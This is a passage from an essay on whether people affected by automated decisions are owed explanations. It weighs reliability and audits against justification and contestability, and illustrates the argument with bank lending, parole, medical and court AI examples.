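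Buijsman connects the argument to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is the usual example. No trial procedure convicts all the guilty and none of the innocent, but a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because the court followed the procedure consistently. Similarly, a bank that wrongly refused an applicant could tell her that it used the best available method on her and on everyone else.

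### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma gave the view its best-known theory, *computational reliabilism*, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming, even if she cannot say how her visual system works. In Durán and Jongsma's example, doctors are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose if a reliable program recommended it. Durán and Jongsma accept that the program stays opaque and say their theory "makes no attempts to solve" this opacity.

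Under this theory, a high test score is not enough to make a program reliable. In a later statement of the theory, Durán lists evidence for reliability that includes formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the culture of the research field. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Requiring more than a high test score makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that experts must know something about what a program uses before they can trust it.

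Buijsman also distinguishes justified belief from justified action. Under reliabilism, a doctor may be justified in believing that the recommended dose is right, but that doesn't settle what she should tell the patient. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) has an example that shows the difference. The world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, a colleague replies that it was a good decision because the best surgeon in the world made it. The surgeon's record is a good reason to let her operate, but it doesn't justify leaving the sponge inside the patient.

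### What an audit can find

On this view, someone must also check the system. Governments have experience with this because large bureaucracies are already opaque. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes how governments came to rely on skilled specialists and on institutions that monitor, audit and control the quality of the work. An auditor may not need to look inside a model, because in a black-box audit she studies which inputs lead to which outputs. Some academics have objected that this forces auditors to rely on rules of thumb and gives them little general understanding of how a system behaves on unusual inputs. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejects the objection in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

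On this view, an applicant could still have a right, but it would be a right to a good decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020) raises the possibility of a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A credit score is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual default rates, so that about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk of default do default. Calibration alone would not give applicants much. If 8 percent of all applicants default, a score that gives everyone an 8 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish between them. A useful right would also need to include a standard for how well the score must tell good borrowers from bad ones.

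Audits of loan and parole decisions are harder because much of the evidence is missing. When a program labels a mole as malignant, a biopsy shows whether it was right. A bank's records show how many of its borrowers defaulted, but not how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A parole board can likewise count the released prisoners who reoffend, but it can't know how many of those it kept in prison would have stayed out of trouble.

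A bank could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This would cost money, and a parole board is unlikely to release prisoners at random. The missing cases are the wrongful refusals, the errors that affected people complain about. London's argument is therefore stronger in medicine, where trials and follow-up tests can reveal mistakes in both directions.

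Flight safety shows both the appeal and the limits of relying on checks. Regulators who understood the 737 MAX's software could have protected passengers better than any leaflet explaining it, but the actual regulators let the aircraft fly. The crashes are evidence that this check failed, but they don't suggest that explaining the software to passengers would have worked better.

### Trust, discrimination and disagreement

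In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan considers three problems that people expect explanations to solve. According to Buijsman's summary, she thinks none of them requires an explainable system.

The *justification problem* is that staff need grounds for believing a system's output. Krishnan's reliabilist answer is that a good track record provides those grounds.

The *non-discrimination problem* is that a system may treat some groups unfairly without anyone noticing. She replies that people can detect bias from the distribution of outcomes, and that engineers can reduce it without an explainable model. Robbins gives an example that supports her, a program that recognises malignant moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on patients with dark skin. The program does not treat skin colour as a reason for a diagnosis, so the problem would not show up in an explanation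 of a single diagnosis, and somebody has to compare the error rates to find it.

Comparing outcomes can show a disparity but not whether the employer or bank has a good reason for it. Even with figures for every applicant who took the same personality test as Kyle Behm, a regulator would have had to ask the employers what the test was supposed to measure.

The *reconciliation problem* arises when a person and a system disagree. Krishnan suggests that the person only needs to know which features the system considered. If a loan officer knows that an applicant signed a contract for a better job yesterday, and that the model ignores new contracts, she has good reason to overrule it. Buijsman doubts this because, in experiments, people who saw how much each feature mattered made little or no better use of a system's advice. His evidence only partly answers Krishnan, because those people saw how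 the system weighed its inputs, while the loan officer uses a list of inputs to find what the model missed.

### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins also thinks that many AI systems can stay opaque, but accuracy is not his only reason. He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it can do, not on who or what makes it. For example, his daughter should explain herself if she hits her brother, but she wouldn't have to if she suddenly started to dance. It would be a mistake to conclude from the hitting that children must be able to explain everything they do, and he thinks that requiring all AI to be explainable is the same mistake.

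On this view a bank need not explain why its fraud detector flagged a payment. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms she made the payment, so a false alarm is only annoying. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) makes a similar point about government decisions. If a video shows a driver going through a red light, the driver can reasonably demand only a short description of the event with the ticket.

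Robbins's most striking example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot cause harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than if the software did not exist. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. In that case, an operator could miss an emergency she would otherwise have caught.

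Robbins thinks a loan refusal needs an explanation even if the system is accurate, because a refusal can change the course of a person's life. He concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions at all. Banks could instead use an older kind of program, in which people write out the rules. He wants the explanation mainly for the bank's staff, because an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio was the problem usually cannot tell whether it was bad enough to justify a refusal.

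He doesn't think better explanation methods would justify using machine learning either. To check an explanation, somebody must already know which considerations are acceptable. In a loan decision, for instance, savings and debts are acceptable and height is not. But a bank that knows this can write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program, so it doesn't need machine learning.

This argument is incomplete because a lender may know that savings and debts are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count, or whether a large debt matters more for someone with an irregular income. The lender can give a model only acceptable information and fit the weights to past loans. An explanation would then show whether the model combined that information sensibly in a particular case.

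### Karlan and Kugelberg's case against the right

Robbins allows that there may be a duty to explain harmful decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases, affected people have no right to most kinds of explanation.

They identify three versions of the right as the most plausible and popular. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, such as why an office stopped a particular woman's benefits. The second rests on public reason, the idea that a state may use its power over citizens only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They think each version is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure the goods its defenders care about.

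An explanation might be unnecessary, impossible to give, or less useful than an audit. Catherine Taylor needed to see and correct her mistaken background report, so she had no need for an account of ChoicePoint's matching method. It may be impossible to give a true account of how a large neural network weighed one applicant's details. In the Australian debt scheme, an audit was arguably better than explanations, because an auditor who compared the averaging rule with the law could have stopped every mistaken notice, while explanations helped only the people who read them and acted on them.

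Other writers also worry that explanations put the work on the wrong people. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), note that very few people use their existing legal right to see the data organisations hold about them, and expect even fewer to use a right to an explanation. A remedy that people must seek for themselves often comes too late to help them, and they may still be unable to tell from the explanation that the system is biased. Edwards and Veale accept that a right to an explanation may be a good place to start, but ask whether a "right to better decisions" would help people more. Taylor also proposes an alternative focused on outcomes. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), by Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, goes further and concludes that a right to explanation could sometimes do users more harm than good. It compares the explanations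 AI tools can give end users with the purposes that reason-giving serves in law, and finds them inadequate for three of those purposes.

Whether an explanation is possible depends on what it has to describe. Tracing one file through a neural network may well be impossible. But Vredenburgh asks the bank for its rules and its reasons for adopting them, and a bank can state those even if nobody can follow the model. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg also argue, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), that meaningful disclosure is possible even for technically inscrutable algorithms.

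Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for decisions in similar areas of social and natural science policy, without good reason for the difference. This is a problem for anyone who argues for a special duty to explain AI decisions. The objection is weaker against *The Right to Explanation*, because Vredenburgh's right also covers paper bureaucracies. She could consistently reply that governments should explain more of their other policies too, but this would make the right more burdensome and so harder to defend under her own condition that the burden be tolerable.

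Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Rarity does matter on Vredenburgh's account, since the interest that a right protects must be widespread. But it is hard to know how rare the cases are, because mistakes that only an explanation would reveal go unrecorded when nobody gives explanations. A fair test would be to take a random sample of refusals, show each person the full reasons and count the errors that ordinary audits had missed. Without such a count, we can only guess whether these cases are rare or common.

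MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary by the research group both philosophers are affiliated with, describes the paper as a call for a more precise understanding of when and why explanations matter. That leaves room for narrower duties to explain, for example in benefits offices, where errors in individual files may be common.

### Criteria that nobody has fixed in advance

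Cordasco and Véliz challenge the basis of Vredenburgh's argument in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They grant that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, but say an explanation must be reliable and verifiable to serve it. By reliable they mean that it accurately reflects why the decision was made, and by verifiable that someone independent can check it. They argue that in many settings an organisation can meet both requirements only by making less accurate decisions.

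The argument concerns *open-ended* settings, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and cannot stipulate them in advance. Suppose a university is hiring the head of a new research laboratory. It could announce that it will appoint the candidate with the most publications and the largest grants. Its explanations would then be true and easy to check, but it would often appoint the wrong person. Or it could let the panel work out what matters as it compares the candidates. The panel might discover during an interview that the laboratory needs someone who can settle disputes between two departments. It would probably choose better, but its members might struggle to state their reasons accurately, and a rejected candidate could not check them. If the university insists on reasons that she can check, the panel will be tempted to fall back on publications and grants.

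Cordasco and Véliz say that this trade-off arises in human decisions and that a structurally similar one arises in AI systems. A learned model finds patterns that nobody specified, which is often why it beats a scorecard. They conclude that always requiring thick explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. They say other grounds, including legality, fairness and trust, can still make a thick explanation obligatory in particular cases.

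This considerably narrows the right to an explanation but doesn't defeat it. Where a legislature has already fixed the criteria, as with a welfare benefit that depends on fortnightly income, giving a true and checkable explanation doesn't reduce accuracy. An office that cannot explain its decision by those criteria may not have applied the law. A parole board applies both a fixed criterion, whether the prisoner has served the minimum term, and an open-ended one, whether he is ready for release. But because the board uses the state's power under a statute, legality and fairness both give him a claim to reasons that a rejected job candidate may lack.

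Lending is harder to classify, because the bank knows it wants to predict whether the applicant will repay but has to discover which facts predict it. If that makes lending open-ended, then on Cordasco and Véliz's argument the applicant's interest in self-advocacy alone does not entitle her to a thick explanation, and she has to appeal to fairness or trust. Vredenburgh could reply that her account requires only high-level rules and reasons, but if those approximate the model poorly, an applicant who plans around them has been misled.

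The argument also depends on how much accuracy is lost by making a system explainable. Buijsman cites four empirical studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between measures of accuracy and measures of explainability. If a bank can find a simple model that predicts defaults about as well as a complex one, it loses little accuracy by using the simple one. The loss may be large in choosing a laboratory head and close to zero in scoring a small loan, so each operator has to measure it before using it to justify not giving explanations.

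### When people work with an accurate system

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should want explanations. His main point is that an accurate system can still lead to wrong decisions. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and people often follow a system's advice when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They made an initial judgment, saw the output of an AI system that was 86 percent accurate, and could then change their minds. They earned extra money for correct answers. People without the system were right 55.5 percent of the time, and people with it 53.9 percent. Buijsman attributes this to participants keeping their own answer in 72 percent of the cases where it differed from the system's.

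That cannot be the whole explanation. When a person and the system disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If people start at 55.5 percent accuracy and defer to the system in 28 percent of disagreements, whether or not it is right, their accuracy should rise by 28 percent of the gap between 55.5 and the system's 86, or about 8.5 points. To end up at 53.9 percent, the people with the system must have started out worse than the comparison group or been more likely to defer when the system was wrong than when it was right. The experiment shows that accurate advice can fail to help, but a loss of 1.6 points is weak evidence that it does harm.

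How often people agree with a system also depends only loosely on how good it is. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, participants who were told that a model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it 81 percent of the time, while those told it was 60 percent accurate agreed 75 percent of the time.

Too much trust causes the opposite problem. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse than recruiters whose system was 75 percent accurate. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones when the system was poor and worse when it was good, apparently because they preferred their own judgment. The study compared two systems, so it does not show that the recruiters would have done better without one, but it does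 show that a bank could buy a more accurate model and make worse decisions.

A larger experiment, published in 2023, tested GPT-4, then new, with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used it did 40 percent better than unaided colleagues on product innovation, but 23 percent worse on a business problem for which the model lacked the context. On that problem, users who had brief training in using the model did 29 percent worse than unaided colleagues, compared with 16 percent worse for untrained users. Newer models might handle the problem well, but the consultants' readiness to accept a poor answer is a separate risk.

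Defenders of reliability can accept these results and keep their position. They can say that auditors should test the model and its users together, since the applicant cares about the decision she receives. They can also say that if people misuse the system's good advice, the bank should let the system decide alone. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He objects to full automation because of other values, and would rather give AI a supporting role in which people can explain the final decision themselves.

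It is also uncertain whether explanations would solve the problem. In most of the experiments Buijsman cites, people who saw standard explanations, such as scores for the importance of each feature, did not rely on the system more wisely. He notes that they were also no better at predicting its outputs, and infers that the methods had not really explained anything. This is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test, because any explanation that fails can be counted as not genuine. His better evidence comes from a few studies in 2023 and 2025 in which researchers designed explanations that made a particular task easier to check. These reduced overreliance and improved performance. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people who received only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when its accuracy fell.

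Staff may also avoid explanations when they can. In a November 2025 working paper by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School (abstract in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges*, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's default predictions to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. According to Harvard D3, they avoided explanations that might make them confront discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the avoidance that depended on their financial incentives almost vanished.

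A second experiment left out fairness, and people still undervalued explanations. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that the amount they would pay for one fell by 25.6 percent after they received private information that made the explanation more useful. A brief tutorial then raised it by 23.7 percent. Altiorem's summary suggests either requiring explanations in some cases or giving auditors access to them. Auditor access would fit the view that a reliable and audited system is enough, since the applicant would still receive no explanation. But the findings cast doubt on a bank's expectation that its own loan officers will notice a discriminatory score.

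### Counting the errors that remain

Buijsman's other argument from outcomes is that explanations help people correct mistakes. People who know the reasons for a decision can point out faulty reasoning, and developers who know why a system went wrong can repair it. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but the causes of many errors are less obvious. An explainable system could therefore make more mistakes than an opaque one at first but end up making fewer.

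An explainable system that makes more errors at first can end up with fewer after appeals, as an invented example shows. An opaque system wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 qualified applicants and allows no appeal, so all 50 errors remain. An explainable system wrongly refuses 80 of the same 1,000. Of those 80 people, 48 (60 percent) appeal and about 34 of the appeals (70 percent) succeed, which leaves about 46 errors.

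The two systems break even when appeals correct 30 of the 80 errors, or 37.5 percent. In the example, appeals correct 60 percent of 70 percent, which is 42 percent. If the opaque system makes *O* errors and the explainable one makes *E*, the break-even share is 1 − *O*/*E*. This share rises as the gap in accuracy widens. If the explainable system made 100 errors instead of 80, appeals would have to correct half of them.

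The result depends heavily on how many people appeal. If the success rate is still 70 percent, at least 54 percent of the wrongly refused applicants must appeal for the system with explanations to match the opaque one. If Edwards and Veale are right that few people use such rights, and only 20 percent appeal, the process corrects about 11 errors and leaves 69, which makes the opaque system clearly better.

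The example is also unfair to the opaque system, because a bank that can't explain its model can still offer an appeal by having an officer look at the file again. If that corrected 10 of the opaque system's 50 errors, 40 would remain, and the explainable system would have to correct 40 of its 80 errors to match it. Anyone who credits explanations with the improvement must show that people who are given reasons appeal more often, or win more often, than people who only know that they can ask for a second look.

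Two systems can make a similar number of errors that fall on different people. Of the 46 people still wrongly refused by the explainable system, 32 never appealed. They probably include many applicants with little time, money or confidence in dealing with banks. Free advocates of the kind Vredenburgh proposes would reduce the number who don't appeal, but somebody has to pay them. The opaque system's 50 errors may be spread more evenly or concentrated in one group, and only a comparison of outcomes would show which.

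Appeals also help the bank find out whether its model rejects people who would repay, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. When an appeal succeeds, the bank lends to someone the model had rejected and can see whether that person repays. An auditor who looks only at ordinary borrowers never gets this information. If 30 of 34 successful appellants repay, the bank has direct evidence that its model is refusing people it should accept, and it can look for what those people have in common before refusing more applicants.

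## The case for justification and a way to contest, not an explanation of the model

An applicant who appeals against a refused loan needs grounds for her appeal, and an account of how the bank's model turned her details into a score may be of little use. Some philosophers and lawyers think the bank instead owes her reasons that show the refusal was right, and a chance to challenge it and have her challenge properly considered. They accept that nobody may ever be able to follow the model from input to output. But they do not think the model's good average record is enough, because the applicant is asking about her own case.

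### Reasons that a model cannot give

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, base their argument on the difference between motivating reasons, which a decision-maker acted on, and normative reasons, which show that the decision is right. They think an explanation of a decision is supposed to give a motivating reason, and that nobody can give one for a large opaque model.

Engineers can use a post-hoc method such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behavior on cases close to the applicant's. The formula fits only those cases, so the next applicant gets a different one. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalization, and warn that people lose faith in a system when they learn that its explanations were unfaithful. A normative reason does not depend on what happened inside the model, so people can give one even if the model stays opaque.

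Their main analogy is an appeal court. An American federal appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She may suspect he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she reviews his reasons, not his motives, which he may not know himself. Babic and colleagues would judge algorithmic decisions in the same way.

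They also argue that people can understand a system perfectly and still have no reason to trust it. They imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants by sensible criteria, except that it penalizes anyone who drives a red sports car. Transparency is not enough to make this program trustworthy, but it is still useful, because people can object to the sports car rule only if they can find it.

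### Ways to justify a decision

Babic and colleagues say that a justification can appeal to the process behind a decision, to its outcomes, or to both. Suppose a program ranks 100 people waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The program ranks all the White patients first. Tom, a Black patient ranked 57th, demands a justification.

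A justification by outcomes would compare how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many healthy years it would add. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race, whatever the consequences. It is hard to see how Tom's position could be justified this way. But if the hospital had drawn lots, it could justify the process by saying that every patient had the same chance. Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but usually not for kidneys, and that the choice between process and outcomes depends on the context.

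The lottery defence depends on how the decision was made, a question that justification was supposed to avoid. A fair draw would put all fifty White patients first about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts, so Tom would have excellent grounds to doubt that the draw took place. A justification that appeals to process includes a claim about how the decision was made, and it fails if that claim is false.

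A hospital may also have to justify its conduct over time. In another of their examples, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first and find that they are turning away Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule may still be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but probably is not if the tests miss illness in Black patients. If the doctors then switch to treating the poorest patients and the totals even out, the result looks fair, but they still have to disclose the switch and give a reason for it.

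Because normative reasons need not have caused the decision, Babic and colleagues see nothing wrong with producing them afterwards, though they object to automating them. A program can find out what most people think is right, but most people have sometimes accepted terrible things, including slavery. Muralidharan and Savulescu use "justification" differently, defining algorithmic justifiability as an algorithm's own ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that it serves fairness, trust, contestation and planning better than transparency does.

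Babic and colleagues think that only some predictions need a justification. Demanding one for each trade that an automated trading system makes would be silly. People have the strongest claim to one when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care or government contracts. In cases between these, an operator could provide a justification on request. Having to justify a decision restrains the powerful, because it commits them to a statement that others can attack. It also makes a society think about its rules, and it can show respect to a patient whom doctors turn away, even if nothing changes for her.

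### What the bank would write

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies a similar idea to credit scoring. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, how they support it. Nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired while she considered a case, but Górski thinks technical explanation methods give borrowers roughly that kind of description.

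Those methods help developers find bugs, but they can confuse everyone else. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that income carries half the weight in its model overall, even though her credit history decided her case. Researchers showed lawyers passages in which a program had marked the words that mattered most to its classification, and the lawyers were unsure what to make of them.

Górski wants the bank to state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them in a chain of argument. He compares a credit score to expert testimony. A judge who relies on an expert must still justify the judgment and cannot just report that the expert has decided.

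Suppose a loan applicant earns 2,000 a month after tax and already pays 900 a month on other debts. The new loan would add 200, bringing her repayments to 55 percent of her income. The bank's limit is 40 percent, because borrowers above it often fall behind. She can dispute each step. One of the debts may already be paid off, the bank may have left out her second job, or the limit may make no sense for someone who pays no rent. A list of model weights would not have given her any of these grounds for dispute.

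### What a person needs in order to contest

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that most explanation methods are of little use for contesting a decision, which is different from seeking *recourse*. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she is currently a poor risk and wants to know how to become a better one, while an applicant who contests the decision thinks the bank has misjudged her.

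Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records, kept another 200 for testing, and looked at the applicants it rejected. One had asked to borrow 1,344, and the nearest counterfactual explanation was that the model would have approved 1,382. Asking for 38 more doesn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model is wrong somewhere. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 and not the refusal at 1,344, so the applicant has found an error near her case without showing that her own refusal was wrong. The researchers had let the tree grow until it overfitted. It was 68 percent accurate on data in which 70 percent of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A bank's model should be less erratic, but the argument doesn't depend on how bad the model is.

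To overturn a decision, a person needs evidence about her own case. Freiesleben and colleagues say the operator should tell her what data it used about her. Records can be out of date or belong to someone else with the same name, as Catherine Taylor's did. The operator should also let her run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model. Suppose a bank refuses her when its file puts her income at 2,000. If she proves that it is 2,600 and the model approves her at that figure, the bank must reverse the refusal or admit that it does not trust its own model.

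She should also be able to add information that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating, for example, can show her professor her drafts, handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. A model with a fixed list of inputs cannot take such evidence into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best use of extra evidence will make no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows how much weight to give the evidence, and a bank has no statistics on most of what applicants might send. In practice, Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which the applicant has to argue that her evidence matters.

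Finally, the operator should tell her how much her result varies among models that are about equally accurate overall, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Such models can give the same person opposite results because developers make many partly arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

Suppose a bank trains 100 such models and finds that 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Only one of these verdicts can be what her data warrant. If the right verdict is to approve her, 70 models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse her, 30 are wrong. So at least 30 of the 100 misjudge her, and the bank had no better reason to use one model than another. In general, the chance that a model chosen in this way gets a person wrong is at least the share of models in the minority:

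*P*(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The applicant has shown that the bank's method is unreliable for her, which is a good reason for somebody to look at her file again. The formula is easily misread as meaning that there is at least a 30 percent chance that this refusal was wrong. But if the bank happened to use one of the 70 models, the refusal may be correct and the other 30 models mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal, but that seems too strong for a 70–30 split. Agreement among the models also proves little, since 100 models that learned from the same biased records can all make the same mistake.

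The models may also disagree for different reasons. Suppose the bank lends only if the chance of repayment is above 80 percent. If the models' estimates for one applicant run from 79 to 81 percent, she is a borderline case. If they run from 40 to 95 percent, the estimates are very uncertain, and the bank should hesitate to rely on any of the models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's details, so that it cannot pick models that support its decision.

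All this would be expensive for lenders, who would have to train many models, check each for fairness, answer whatever applicants sent in, and risk revealing trade secrets through the queries. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest is close to meaningless without this information, and that an operator who cannot support people in contesting a decision perhaps should not automate it.

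Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold the bank to its own aims. The applicant can argue that she would repay, but not that it is unfair to count where she lives. A prisoner could correct the date of his first arrest but could not object to the board's using it. To make such objections, people need reasons for the rule itself, which Babic and colleagues and Górski ask for. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want an accurate decision. They leave open who would supply the evidence and who would mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

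In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer built a framework for contesting decisions by appeal to norms. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. An applicant could then go beyond correcting her file and argue that a refusal breaks a standard the bank is supposed to follow. But the tool requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of how strong each argument is. A bank would have to decide in advance whether, for instance, ten years without a missed payment outweighs a job that ends in June. That may be feasible for a welfare benefit with fixed rules, but much harder for lending, where the bank is still finding out what matters.

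### Contesting a court's AI

Courts already give reasons and let people respond to them, so they are a natural setting for examining the purpose of contestation. Judges have begun to use AI to help them. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcomes of cases, and Sweden uses OxRec to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines what litigants need in order to contest such tools, and shows that the answer depends on why a fair procedure matters.

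A law-and-economics approach tries to minimize the cost of wrong judgments plus the cost of the procedures that prevent them. It supports explanations only if they prevent errors that would cost more than the explanations do, so people with small traffic cases might get none. Ronald Dworkin's theory gives a person a right to the judgment the law entitles her to, even if society would gain by denying it, but not a right to the most accurate procedure possible. Both approaches value letting people contest decisions because doing so corrects errors. Under either approach, a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the system did is of little use, because the litigant will look for errors in the wrong place.

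Dignitarian theories hold that courts should treat litigants as rational people who take part in deciding their own cases. On this view, an explanation that is only a plausible approximation may be enough, because it gives the litigant reasons to debate. A relational approach starts from the fact that people learn whether they count as equals from how officials treat them. It emphasizes *voice*, meaning that officials listen attentively even when nothing the person says could change the outcome. Unfaithful explanations can also be acceptable on this approach, as long as people feel that the court cares about them and wants to be fair.

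Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a court could give a litigant a friendly, comprehensible but false explanation, which could leave her feeling respected while the system kept making the same mistake. They call such explanations "procedural sedatives". They prefer the relational approach because it pays attention to litigants with little money, time or expertise, but they think those litigants must also have a real chance to find errors. They therefore ask for explanations that are specific to the case and faithful to the system, even if this sometimes means using a less accurate system. They disagree on this with Babic and colleagues, who would let a court rely on reasons unrelated to how the system reached its output.

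### A sound reason that played no part

Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant with the 55 percent repayments mainly because of her postcode. An employee then looked through her file, noticed that her repayments were over the 40 percent limit, and wrote to her about it. Everything in the letter is true, and the limit is sensible.

The letter answers the question of whether the bank should have lent to her. But she will naturally read it as the reason the bank refused her, and act on it. She might spend a year paying off debts that cost her 400 a month, which would bring her repayments down to 35 percent of her income, and then apply again. The model would refuse her again because she has not moved house. The bank has misled her, even though everything in its letter is true.

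Babic and colleagues can reply that they concede in a note that a justification is worse to the extent that its narrative misleads, and that they reject justifications that serve as an "opiate for the masses". They also never promised that she would learn the bank's motives. So the bank could write that it checked the refusal and found it within the bank's lending limits, without suggesting that the limits led to it. This would be honest, but she still would not know that her postcode counts against her.

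A better reply is that staff can look for reasons before a decision is final. Babic and colleagues quote Derek Parfit and John Broome's remark that a normative reason becomes our motivating reason when we act for it. Suppose a loan officer must find a sound reason before sending any refusal, and approves the loan if she can't. Then the repayment limit is why the refusal stands, even though the model flagged the file for another reason. The bank can test whether this is happening by counting reversals. If an officer reviews 1,000 refusals and reverses none, she is probably writing the letters without checking whether the refusals are justified.

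Even a conscientious officer would miss one kind of unfairness. Suppose the repayments of 100 applicants would exceed the limit, and the model approves the 60 who live in wealthy areas and refuses the other 40. The officer sees only the refusals, and correctly finds that each applicant's repayments would exceed the limit. Babic and colleagues have a good answer to this case. On their account, a justification must also cover how benefits and harms fall across people, so a bank that ignores its limit for wealthy neighbourhoods has not justified enforcing it elsewhere.

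But the applicant cannot discover this from her letter. Someone has to compare her with the people the bank approved. The bank's actual grounds also matter more here than they do in the appeal court analogy. Babic and colleagues admit that a court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Using a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity seems closer to taking a bribe than to having a judge's ordinary leanings.

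They also say that a false justification at least commits the decision-maker to something that others can examine. This commitment protects people less as justifications become easier to produce. Górski concedes that a language model could write "seemingly convincing" ones from a case file, and that such models sometimes present falsehoods as fact. He hopes to control this with a layer of logical rules that describe how the scoring system works, but the justification would then depend on an account of the system.

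### Contesting reasons nobody has given

A person can dispute a conclusion without knowing how anybody reached it. Catherine Taylor could prove that she had no criminal record, and a loan applicant can show that she has always repaid her loans. Kaminski and Urban, cited by Metikoš and van Domselaar, therefore overstate the case when they call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". But a person cannot criticize an inference she has not seen. If the bank treats the applicant's postcode as a sign of unreliability but writes to her only about her debts, she will argue about her debts and leave the postcode inference unchallenged.

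The queries that Freiesleben and colleagues propose would help her. She could enter her own details with a different postcode and see the refusal become an approval, which would give her a causal explanation that the bank never did. Babic and colleagues' complaint about post-hoc methods would not apply, because a query returns the model's real output, not an approximation. Under this version of the position, people would not be owed an account of the model's inner workings but would still get a good deal of information about its behaviour. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that a legal right to an explanation could include access to such queries.

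This brings the position close to Vredenburgh's. The normative explanations she asks for also state a rule and the reasons for it, but the rule must be one the institution actually uses. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) likewise argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system.

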